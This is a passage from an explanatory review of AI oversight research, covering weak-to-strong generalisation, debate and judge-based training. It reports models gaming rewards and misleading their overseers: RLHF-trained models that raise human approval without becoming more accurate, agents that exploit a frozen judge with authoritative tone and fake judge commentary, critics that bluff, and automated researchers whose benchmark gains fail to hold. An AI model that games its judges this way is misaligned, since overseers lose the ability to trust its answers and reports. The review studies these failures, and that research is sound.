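| Reluctant, weakened mainly in consultancy | 40% | 25% | 40 / 50 points | 10 points |

The last row may describe GPT-4 in Michael and colleagues' experiment, where the model was bad at lying as a consultant and debate showed no advantage. Newer models may be better at lying on instruction, and the ratings from GPT-5-chat suggest that being told to argue against their own answers could make their arguments clearer. To test how much this matters, experimenters could record the agent's own answer before assigning it a side, then compare the results when it argues for a false answer it believes with the results when it argues for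 one it rejects. Carro and colleagues could not make this comparison because their questions had no correct answers.

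## What does an agent learn from a judge who never hears it?

In supervised judging, the agent can't talk the judge into a mistake, but it earns its reward by matching the judge's answers, including the wrong ones. Suppose a judge answers 100 two-choice questions and gets 80 right, and the agent earns one point for each match:

| Agent | Points where the judge is right | Points where the judge is wrong | Total reward | True answers |
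|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the judge | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Always tells the truth | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

Truthful answers get far more reward than false ones on average, which is why supervised judging had a high ASD in the four-way experiment. But copying the judge's answers gets even more. Whether an agent learns to copy depends on whether it can tell which 20 questions the judge gets wrong.

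If the judge has a 20% chance of making a random error on every question, the agent can't predict which questions the judge will get wrong. Its best guess at the judge's answer to a new question is therefore the true answer, which matches the judge's 80% of the time. An agent that gave false answers to a random fifth of the questions would match only 68% of the time, because its errors would rarely coincide with the judge's.

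Now suppose the judge makes 16 of the 20 mistakes on problems like the bakery one, by taking a fraction of the original total instead of what is left. If the 100 questions include 40 such problems, the judge gets 24 of them right, so an agent scores 24 points on them by answering truthfully and 16 by copying the mistake. If they include only 25, the judge gets nine right, and an agent that copies the mistake on all of them scores 16 points instead of nine. Copying an error therefore scores more points than answering truthfully when the agent can recognise a group of questions that the judge gets wrong more than half the time.

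### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested what strong models learn from a weak model's answers. They trained a small model, the judge, on true answers. The judge then answered new questions, and they trained a larger model, the agent, to reproduce its answers. They also trained another copy of the larger model on true answers to show what it could achieve with perfect supervision. The agent learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, but as in supervised judging, its training favoured agreement with a judge who had heard no argument.

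The main measure was performance gap recovered (PGR), defined here as the share of the performance gap between the judge and the perfectly supervised model that the agent closes. An agent that copies the judge exactly has a PGR of zero.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest. Agents outperformed their judges in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts:

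| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of the most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 20% even with very weak judges, often above 50% for the largest agents | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest judges, above 40% for some small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size helped, especially for large agents |
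| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the replies, without preference labels, added about 10 to 20 points |

The change that helped on language questions was a confidence term, which makes the agent more confident in its own predictions even when they contradict the labels. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, later found consistent weak-to-strong generalisation on 21 language datasets. Most of the modifications it tried did not help, and only a version of the confidence term showed signs of helping consistently.

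The weakest results came from the task closest to training a real assistant, predicting people's preferences as a reward model does in RLHF.

### Did the agents copy the judge's errors?

The agents copied some of the judge's mistakes. An agent that copied none could agree with the judge only on questions the judge got right, so its rate of agreement could not exceed the judge's accuracy. Burns and colleagues found that agreement often exceeded the judge's accuracy by a noticeable margin.

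Copying also increased during training. When the gap between judge and agent was large, the agent's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell, even before the agent had seen all the training questions once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 points on the preference task and 15 on the language questions. But an overseer would need true answers to find that moment, and would not have them for questions beyond human ability.

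Larger agents copied fewer of the judge's mistakes than smaller ones. This is encouraging, but it may hold only when the judge is also a model. Language models learn from a lot of human writing, so a very capable one may predict human mistakes much more easily than a small model's.

Burns and colleagues tested this concern by making the judge's errors easier or harder to predict. In one test, the judge and the agent were simple classifiers with different amounts of information about science questions. When the judge used a subset of the agent's information, the agent could reproduce the judge's reasoning and ended up hardly more accurate than the judge. The agent became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on when the judge's errors were replaced with the same number of random ones.

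A more extreme test added a sentence to every question giving the judge's answer. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term. The agents were as capable as before, but they could now easily copy the judge's answer. A similar situation arises when a person states their opinion before asking for an agent's answer, or when the agent can infer that opinion without being told.

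### Which judges make good teachers?

A judge's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how often an agent trained on its judgments will be right. Given enough questions, a judge who is right 75% of the time and errs at random could teach an agent to be almost always right, while a judge who is right 80% of the time but errs predictably might teach it to be right only 80% of the time. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves a general version of this for a simplified class of models. The agent learns only some of a judge's errors, and which ones it learns depends on the agent. Weighting several judges by their own errors can therefore give results arbitrarily worse than the best weighting.

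A judge also has more to teach if it knows things the agent doesn't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. Their measure uses the models' probabilities, but it builds on a simpler one:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

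Suppose a judge and an agent each get 80 of 100 two-choice questions right before the agent is trained. By chance, they would agree on 68. If they share four mistakes, they agree on 68, their similarity score is 0, and the judge has the right answer to 16 of the agent's 20 mistakes. If they share 16 mistakes, they agree on 92, the score is 0.75, and the judge has the right answer to only four. In 180 training runs, covering 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, agents gained more on tasks where they differed more from the judge (p < 0.01).

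Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If this continues, a model agent will have less to learn from a model judge, and agreement between them will be weaker evidence that an answer is true.

Reading the agent's answers does not solve this problem. In another of their experiments, nine judge models marked written answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct. It marked only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers as correct, although Llama scored ten percentage points higher than Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the test.

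### More labels, and more confidence

More labels can either improve an agent or teach it the judge's errors. In a toy experiment, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) trained a strong network on labels from a weak one. With 75 examples, the strong network reproduced every label, right or wrong, and was about as accurate on new examples as the weak network. With 2,000, it became more accurate than the weak network. In another run, the strong network was almost perfect on new examples but matched the training labels only about as often as the weak network was right. Similarly, the truthful agent agrees with the judge on 80 questions out of 100.

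Burns and colleagues instead expected unlimited data to lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. The outcome depends on whether the errors follow a pattern the agent can learn. More examples make isolated mistakes harder to memorise but consistent ones easier to learn. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, likewise recommends against training too long on weak labels.

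Another remedy is to trust the agent where it is confident, as the confidence term does. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers judges and data with systematic biases, such as those linked to demographic groups, and proposes retraining the agent on the examples it is most confident about. This helps only if the agent's confident answers tend to be true. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* that a strong model can become confidently wrong on the examples its weak teacher doesn't understand. If an agent had confidently learned the judge's mistake about fractions, retraining would make it surer of that mistake.

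Labels that are whole written answers contain more errors than labels that only choose between two options. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) used weak models' writing to teach GPT-4o mini a persona. Training directly on that writing made GPT-4o mini's answers less accurate. Having GPT-4o mini refine the weak models' answers preserved accuracy but did not fully teach the persona.

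The highest PGRs are recent. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), Shi, Cheng and colleagues reached up to 100% with some models by improving both the labels and the questions. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial with a 0.5-billion-parameter judge and a 4-billion-parameter agent on a set of chat data. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Copies of Claude, working as automated researchers, reached 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

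However, The Decoder reported that the gain disappeared in production. The nine copies of Claude had access to an evaluation server, and measuring PGR requires true answers. A method chosen for its score on one dataset may fit that dataset unusually well. An overseer without true answers also could not choose methods this way.

### Can a debate improve the labels?

If the judge's errors limit the agent, one remedy is to help the judge before it labels anything. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) did this by combining debate with supervised judging. Two copies of Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, argued for opposite answers over three turns. The judge, the smaller Qwen-7B, trained on questions with debate transcripts and true answers. It then labelled new questions after reading debates about them, and another copy of Qwen-14B trained on the labels.

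In the main version, four judges each trained on a different set of debates, and the label was their average prediction. The table gives accuracy, with PGR in brackets. The tasks are science questions (SciQ), yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA) and people's preferences between chatbot replies (AnthropicHH).

| What was trained, and on what | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
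|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, true answers without debates | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| Agent, labels from that judge | 91.5% (44%) | 88.0% (51%) | 88.2% (30%) | 49.5% (35%) |
| Agent, labels after consultancy | 91.5% (44%) | 87.8% (46%) | 88.3% (35%) | 49.3% (25%) |
| Agent, labels from one judge after debate | 91.7% (50%) | 88.2% (56%) | 88.4% (39%) | 49.5% (35%) |
| Agent, labels from four judges after different debates | 92.6% (76%) | 88.7% (69%) | 88.8% (57%) | 50.2% (70%) |
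| Agent, true answers | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |

The PGRs make the improvement look larger than it is. The gap between the unaided judge and the perfectly supervised agent was only two to four percentage points, so four judges with debates raised the agent's accuracy by just 0.6 to 1.1 points over ordinary weak labels. On AnthropicHH, even the agent trained on true answers barely beat chance, so the PGR of 70% there means very little.

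Most of the gain came from using several different debates. With one judge, debate raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points over unaided labels. Averaging four judges that had trained on the same debates added at most another 0.2 points. Debate with one judge beat random consultancy by 0.1 to 0.4 points, though Lang and colleagues acknowledge that random consultancy is a weak baseline.

Like the trained judges in the image game, this judge needed true answers to learn from. The agent in training never addressed the judge, but other copies of the same model did, and they received no reward from the verdict. If an overseer trained one model both to debate and to match the resulting labels, the model could learn to argue for labels that were easy to match.

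### When are labels safer than approval?

An agent that perfectly copies an unaided judge is as accurate as the judge on similar questions, or 80 out of 100 in the opening example. An agent that wins approval by argument has no such minimum accuracy, because it can also persuade the judge to give wrong answers to the 80 questions the judge would have answered correctly alone. In the COVID-19 experiment, consultants who argued against a judge's correct first answer changed the judge's mind about half the time.

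An unaided judge's errors are also easier to measure, since they don't change as the agent becomes more persuasive. An overseer could check 200 of the judge's labels against verified answers and estimate the judge's accuracy to within about six percentage points. If the agent later agreed with the judge on similar questions clearly more often than the judge was right, it would be copying some of the judge's mistakes. When the agent's arguments affect the verdict, an error rate measured before training may not hold afterwards.

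Labels from a judge who never hears the agent are therefore the safer training signal when the judge is usually right, its mistakes are scattered, and the agent is persuasive. These conditions don't hold when the judge lacks the knowledge the question requires. On Jiang and colleagues' expert-level questions, GPT-4o mini was usually wrong on its own, so an agent rewarded for matching its answers would usually be rewarded for a false one. The judge then needs evidence from someone who knows more, preferably evidence it can verify, but accepting that help gives the agent a chance to mislead it.

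## What happens when an agent is trained to win the judge's approval?

Tests with prompted agents show in which direction a judge's verdicts would change an agent at the start of training. They don't show how the agent would behave by the end, because it keeps trying new behavior during training and learns whatever the judge rewards.

Khan and colleagues picked the most convincing of several drafts, which imitates only a little training. Choosing among 16 drafts can make a habit at most 16 times as common, so a trick that appears in one answer in a million would still be very rare. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a limit of all methods that only select from what a model already writes. Reinforcement learning can reach such a trick gradually, by rewarding partial versions of it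 first.

### People judging before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects people's ability to spot mistakes in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two models with about seven billion parameters each, small by today's standards. One answered QuALITY's story questions and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs for APPS, a collection of programming problems. People judged answers to 250 questions from each collection without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after the training. They had three minutes for a story question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests.

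Wen and colleagues trained both models with a stand-in for human approval and did not tell either one to mislead. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, which were much like the tests people had written in a pilot study.

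| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | People's error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was unearned. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. In the first row, people were wrong more often than chance after training. Their errors rose by almost 16 points while their approval rose by only six, so they must also have rejected more correct answers.

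The judges spent as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless. Even so, between 71% and 90% of them made more errors after the models were trained, depending on the task. The evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten judges (p = 0.049). The trained models generally defended wrong answers more coherently, and their wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the judges' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

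### The first trained debaters

Wen and colleagues trained one agent with no opponent. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) had already described work at Anthropic on training debaters, which found no significant rise in judge accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first clear rise in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to argue for assigned answers about stories the judge could not read.

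Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Before training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although half of them were defending false answers. The researchers therefore trained it on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies, which made it more accurate and its confidence more realistic. The debater then wrote alternative speeches for the same side of a question. Each speech's score was the confidence the judge was expected to have in that side at the end of the debate, and training made the debater more likely to produce the higher-scoring speech. The debater's training did not use the correct answers.

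Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points during debate training (p < 10⁻⁶). Because the same model argued both sides, the rise means training helped the truthful side more than the lying one. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such rise. The judge did not question these consultants, so the setup was the same as RLHF-style judging except that the consultant gave a second speech.

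Double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer, closed most of the gap in accuracy between debate and a single consultant. But the judge did not become more accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. This suggests that most of debate's advantage at any given point in training comes from the judge seeing two opposing cases, while the improvement during training depends on the debaters answering each other. The second conclusion is less secure, because Arnesen and colleagues trained the consultants only to persuade a judge who read one case.

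They also tried several ways of turning the judge's confidence into a reward. Debaters rewarded with the confidence itself beat those rewarded with its logarithm or log-odds in nearly 60% of debates. The scoring rule therefore affects how persuasive an agent becomes, as well as its theoretical incentives.

Every debater in this experiment had to defend the answer it was given, so training could teach it to argue better for the true answer but not to choose that answer.

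### A frozen judge and an agent that chooses its answer

Kenton and colleagues removed that restriction in 2026. Their agent, a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to solve competition-style mathematics problems and could give any answer. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The judge's weights stayed frozen, so any change in its behaviour came from its input.

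In one group of runs, the judge read only the agent's solution, as in RLHF-style judging. In the other group, the judge also read a critique, and the same model was trained as both proposer and critic. A further run based the reward on the true answers, to show what the agent could achieve with perfect feedback. The other runs used true answers only to measure the results.

| What set the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
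|---|---|---|
| A judge reading the solution | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward went on rising |
| A judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed close to its peak |
| The true answer | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Without a critic, the judge became increasingly bad at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, as measured by the Matthews correlation between its verdicts and the truth. The agent learned to sound authoritative, rely on unproven shortcuts and add commentary written as if by the judge or an opponent. Such commentary appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

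With a critic, the judge remained able to tell correct answers from incorrect ones for much longer. The agent still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other habits. The agent's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training. At its peak, debate scored 74.7, compared with 72.6 for RLHF-style judging and 77.3 for training on true answers, so it closed 45% of the gap between them.

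The lack of a decline matters more than the two-point gain because an overseer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks. Under debate, an overseer could have stopped training at any point after the first 40% and had roughly the best agent.

The experiment also points to a reason why judges are so easy to exploit. An agent trained on true answers did much better on its training problems than on new ones, but the difference in reward was far smaller for agents trained on a judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because each new problem requires its own mathematics, whereas an agent can exploit the same weakness in the judge on every problem. If so, an agent could learn to fool the judge from a small number of problems where this is easy, then do the same on all the others.

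### Instructions and incentives

Training for reward also overrode instructions. In one set of runs, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to hide an error in its solution and give a wrong final answer. It obeyed at first, and its accuracy was low. It then learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and its peak accuracy was about the same as that of an agent with the normal prompt. With no critic and a weaker judge, the agent learned to ignore the instruction in about the first fifth of training, then began to exploit the judge.

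Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a prompt is much easier to override than a tendency learned in earlier training. It still bears on the experiments with assigned roles, because an agent prompted to lie may stop as soon as lying is rewarded less than telling the truth, and an honest one may start lying as soon as lying is rewarded more.

The critic showed the second pattern. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was correct. Late in training, it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to be an honest broker.

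### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate could make up for a poor judge by stopping the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve a problem itself and had to rely on what the agents wrote.

Without a critic, the agent exploited the weakened judge sooner than it had exploited the normal one. A single critique helped, but less than it had with the normal judge. Adding a rebuttal by the proposer kept the judge's verdicts more informative and made the agent more accurate than a critique alone did. The agent's accuracy then came close to what one critique had produced with the normal judge. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

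This result differs from the experiments with prompted agents, where one round was usually as good as several. Here the extra turn mattered only when the judge was weak and the agents had learned to win. Yet the extra turns were poor. The critic bluffed and made false claims about what the proposer had written, and the proposer answered in emphatic and accusing language. Kenton and colleagues can't say exactly why the judge did better after reading them, though they note that the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than after a critique alone.

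### Other ways to protect the judge

Kenton and colleagues tested an RLHF-style comparison by showing the judge two of the agent's solutions to the same problem and rewarding the one it preferred. The agent learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge read a single solution. Although seeing a correct solution next to a wrong one could expose the error, the comparison also trained the agent more efficiently towards whatever the judge liked, and correctness was only part of that. This was a preliminary run without held-out problems, but it suggests that competition between answers gives little protection when neither side examines the other's work.

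Asking the agent to write its solution in short numbered steps did not help either. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with free-form solutions, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics.

A critic gave protection only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of its critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the experiment that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in those runs. They then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over, but let the critic reason privately at any length. They now think that players in debate training will normally exploit the judge unless the designers restrain them.

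Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a 150-word limit prevents the critic from explaining them fully. The limit also restricts only length, so it doesn't prevent the bold type, capital letters and trivial objections to the wording of problems that the critic also used.

Kenton and colleagues are willing to tolerate some lying by the critic if its attacks lead to better first answers, because developers would deploy only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who argues the case whatever the truth. But the proposer and critic are the same model with different prompts, so learning to bluff as a critic might make it less honest in other work. Kenton and colleagues leave the effects of debate training on deception to future research.

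In a further test, Kenton and colleagues fixed the proposer's solutions and used true answers to reward the critic. When the reward was for classifying solutions correctly, the critic learned to do so reasonably well. When the reward was for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too hard to shift or too erratic for the critic to learn from. A weak judge can therefore limit debate even when the critic can identify correct solutions and is trained to help the judge do the same.

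### How secure is debate's lead?

The estimated probability that debate had the higher peak is 99.87%, but this overstates the certainty because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Such attempts tend to succeed or fail together, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. The number of training runs is a better guide to the strength of the evidence. There were three runs without a critic and four with one, and the four differed in word limit or prompt. Even if every run with a critic had peaked higher than every run without one, chance alone would produce that order one time in 35.

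The 45% figure is even less precise. Debate would have closed only 23% of the gap if its true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval. It would have closed 66% if the peak with true answers, which comes from a single run, were 75.9%, the lower end of that peak's own interval.

The agents also learned at different speeds. To keep training stable with two players, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. Slower learning alone would delay exploitation of the judge. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because debate also reached a higher peak and the proposer had apparently stopped improving well before the end. A run without a critic at the same reduced rate would show how much of the delay slower learning accounts for.

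The experiment compared only debate and RLHF-style judging. It did not include consultancy, in which the judge questions the agent, so it does not show whether a judge's questions would have restrained the agent as well as a critic did. It also did not include supervised judging, in which the agent would have trained on the judge's own answers.

Marking solutions by their final answer may also have made the judge's task harder than necessary. A solution with a faulty step can still end with the right number, so even after the critic finds the fault, the judge has to work out the answer independently to be sure. Debate is supposed to spare the judge this work. In mathematics, though, a critic can appeal to a fixed truth, and Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have much more trouble separating sound arguments from merely plausible ones on subjective questions.

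### When the critic exploits the judge

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time and saw the critic, not the proposer, exploit the judge. They trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The shorter version of debate had a proposal and a critique, and the longer one added a rebuttal and a final reply by the critic. They call their comparison without a critic "consultancy", but it included no questions from the judge, so it was RLHF-style judging.

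The proposer became more accurate under every protocol. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate did better than RLHF-style judging but worse than training on true answers. When Qwen judged its own debates, the protocols produced similar accuracy, probably because Qwen could distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start.

In the longer debates, however, the Llama judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 steps of training. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, sometimes after agreeing with it, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly with the Qwen judge.

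The proposer could keep improving while its judge got worse because training depends on the difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions, which an inaccurate judge can preserve. For example, if a judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 4% of wrong ones, a correct solution is still five times as likely to earn a reward. Wells and colleagues also compared eight attempts at the same problem and reinforced those that scored above the average of the eight, so a general fall in approval largely cancelled out.

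A lone agent that exploits the judge raises the reward for answers written in a persuasive style, and learning that style competes with learning mathematics. An overbearing critic instead lowers the reward for all answers. This does less harm until the judge rejects nearly all solutions, correct or not, and the rewards for correct and incorrect solutions differ too little to learn from. The collapse in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit fits this account.

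Wells and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from their result. They ran each protocol once, with one random seed, and spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on the prompts for the comparison without a critic. They also did not test a critic that stays fixed while the proposer learns, so they can't tell whether training the critic contributed anything.

### Does the critic have to learn too?

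Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) examines this question without training any weights. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as the judge and estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers could imitate an agent under growing pressure to win by selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest. They could also put pressure on the critic separately by selecting the critiques that lowered the judge's rating most.

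The experiments used 28 programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs, all of which Sonnet solved only some of the time. When the judge saw only the solutions, selecting the ones it rated highest raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles, but on the programs accuracy fell as approval rose. Adding a critique eliminated this fall. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. When the proposer was instead given more room to think, so that it wrote as much as a whole debate, it did worse than debate on programs and puzzles but better on proofs.

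Selecting stronger critiques made almost no difference on average. An ordinary prompted critic did as well as one under pressure to win. A follow-up comment reports that averaging the judge's ratings over several critiques helped a good deal. Choosing the most damaging critique added little further benefit, except on programs with a rebuttal.

One published example suggests why more pressure on the critic may not produce more truthful critiques. In the problem, a walker moves at random along the arms of a star until it has visited every point. With two arms of one step each, the proposed program gives an average of six moves. The correct average is five, because the walker takes one move to reach the first end, one to return, and three more on average to reach the other end. In a weak critique, the critic calculated six for this case and found no fault, which left the judge at 59% in favour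 of the program. In a stronger critique, the critic gave the answer as four, and the judge's rating fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The program is wrong on this case, but the critic's answer of four is also wrong, and the judge still rewarded it.

### Why do the experiments disagree?

Kenton and colleagues think that Wells and colleagues chose problems that were too easy. Qwen could already solve most of them and the stronger judge was close to perfect, so Wells and colleagues limited each turn to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The limit may have hurt the critic in particular, because a critic with little space to reason has trouble finding a real flaw, and harsh language is then its best remaining way to win.

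The judge's strength probably matters too. Kenton and colleagues' judge normally reasoned at length before its verdict and was not swayed by most of the critic's bluffing. After they weakened the judge, the critic's bluffing swayed it easily, much as in the experiment with the Llama judge. The two studies agree on this point more than their headline results suggest.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules, under which the critic always gained from a rejection and always had the last word. The single-critique debates in the Google experiment had the same two features, yet the judge remained reliable, so these rules alone are not enough to make a judge unreliable when the critic has at most 150 words and the judge is fairly capable. The weakened judge did better when the proposer could reply, though, which supports the concern about the last word. Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides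 make their final statements at the same time, or penalising a critic whose objection the proposer can show to be spurious.

The results also differ for the agent without a critic, which kept improving in Wells and colleagues' experiment but got worse in the other. Wells and colleagues' cost estimate is for a run of 100 steps, so their experiment may have ended before the agent found the judge's weaknesses.

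The sharpest disagreement is over whether the critic must be trained alongside the agent. Kenton and colleagues concluded that it must, because in preliminary runs a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic was enough. But its method selects solutions separately for each problem, so it can't reproduce an agent that discovers a blind spot in a fixed critic and exploits it on every later problem. That would make a fixed critic look safer than it is.

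But the evidence against fixed critics is also weak. The fixed critics in the Google runs were existing models accessed through an API, so they may have failed because they were different models rather than because they did not learn. Wells and colleagues mention unpublished work at Arcadia Alignment in which a fixed critic may outperform a trained one. If that result holds in full training runs, the benefit would come from giving the judge a second opinion, and the contest between two learning agents, which is central to Irving and colleagues' argument for debate, would add little.
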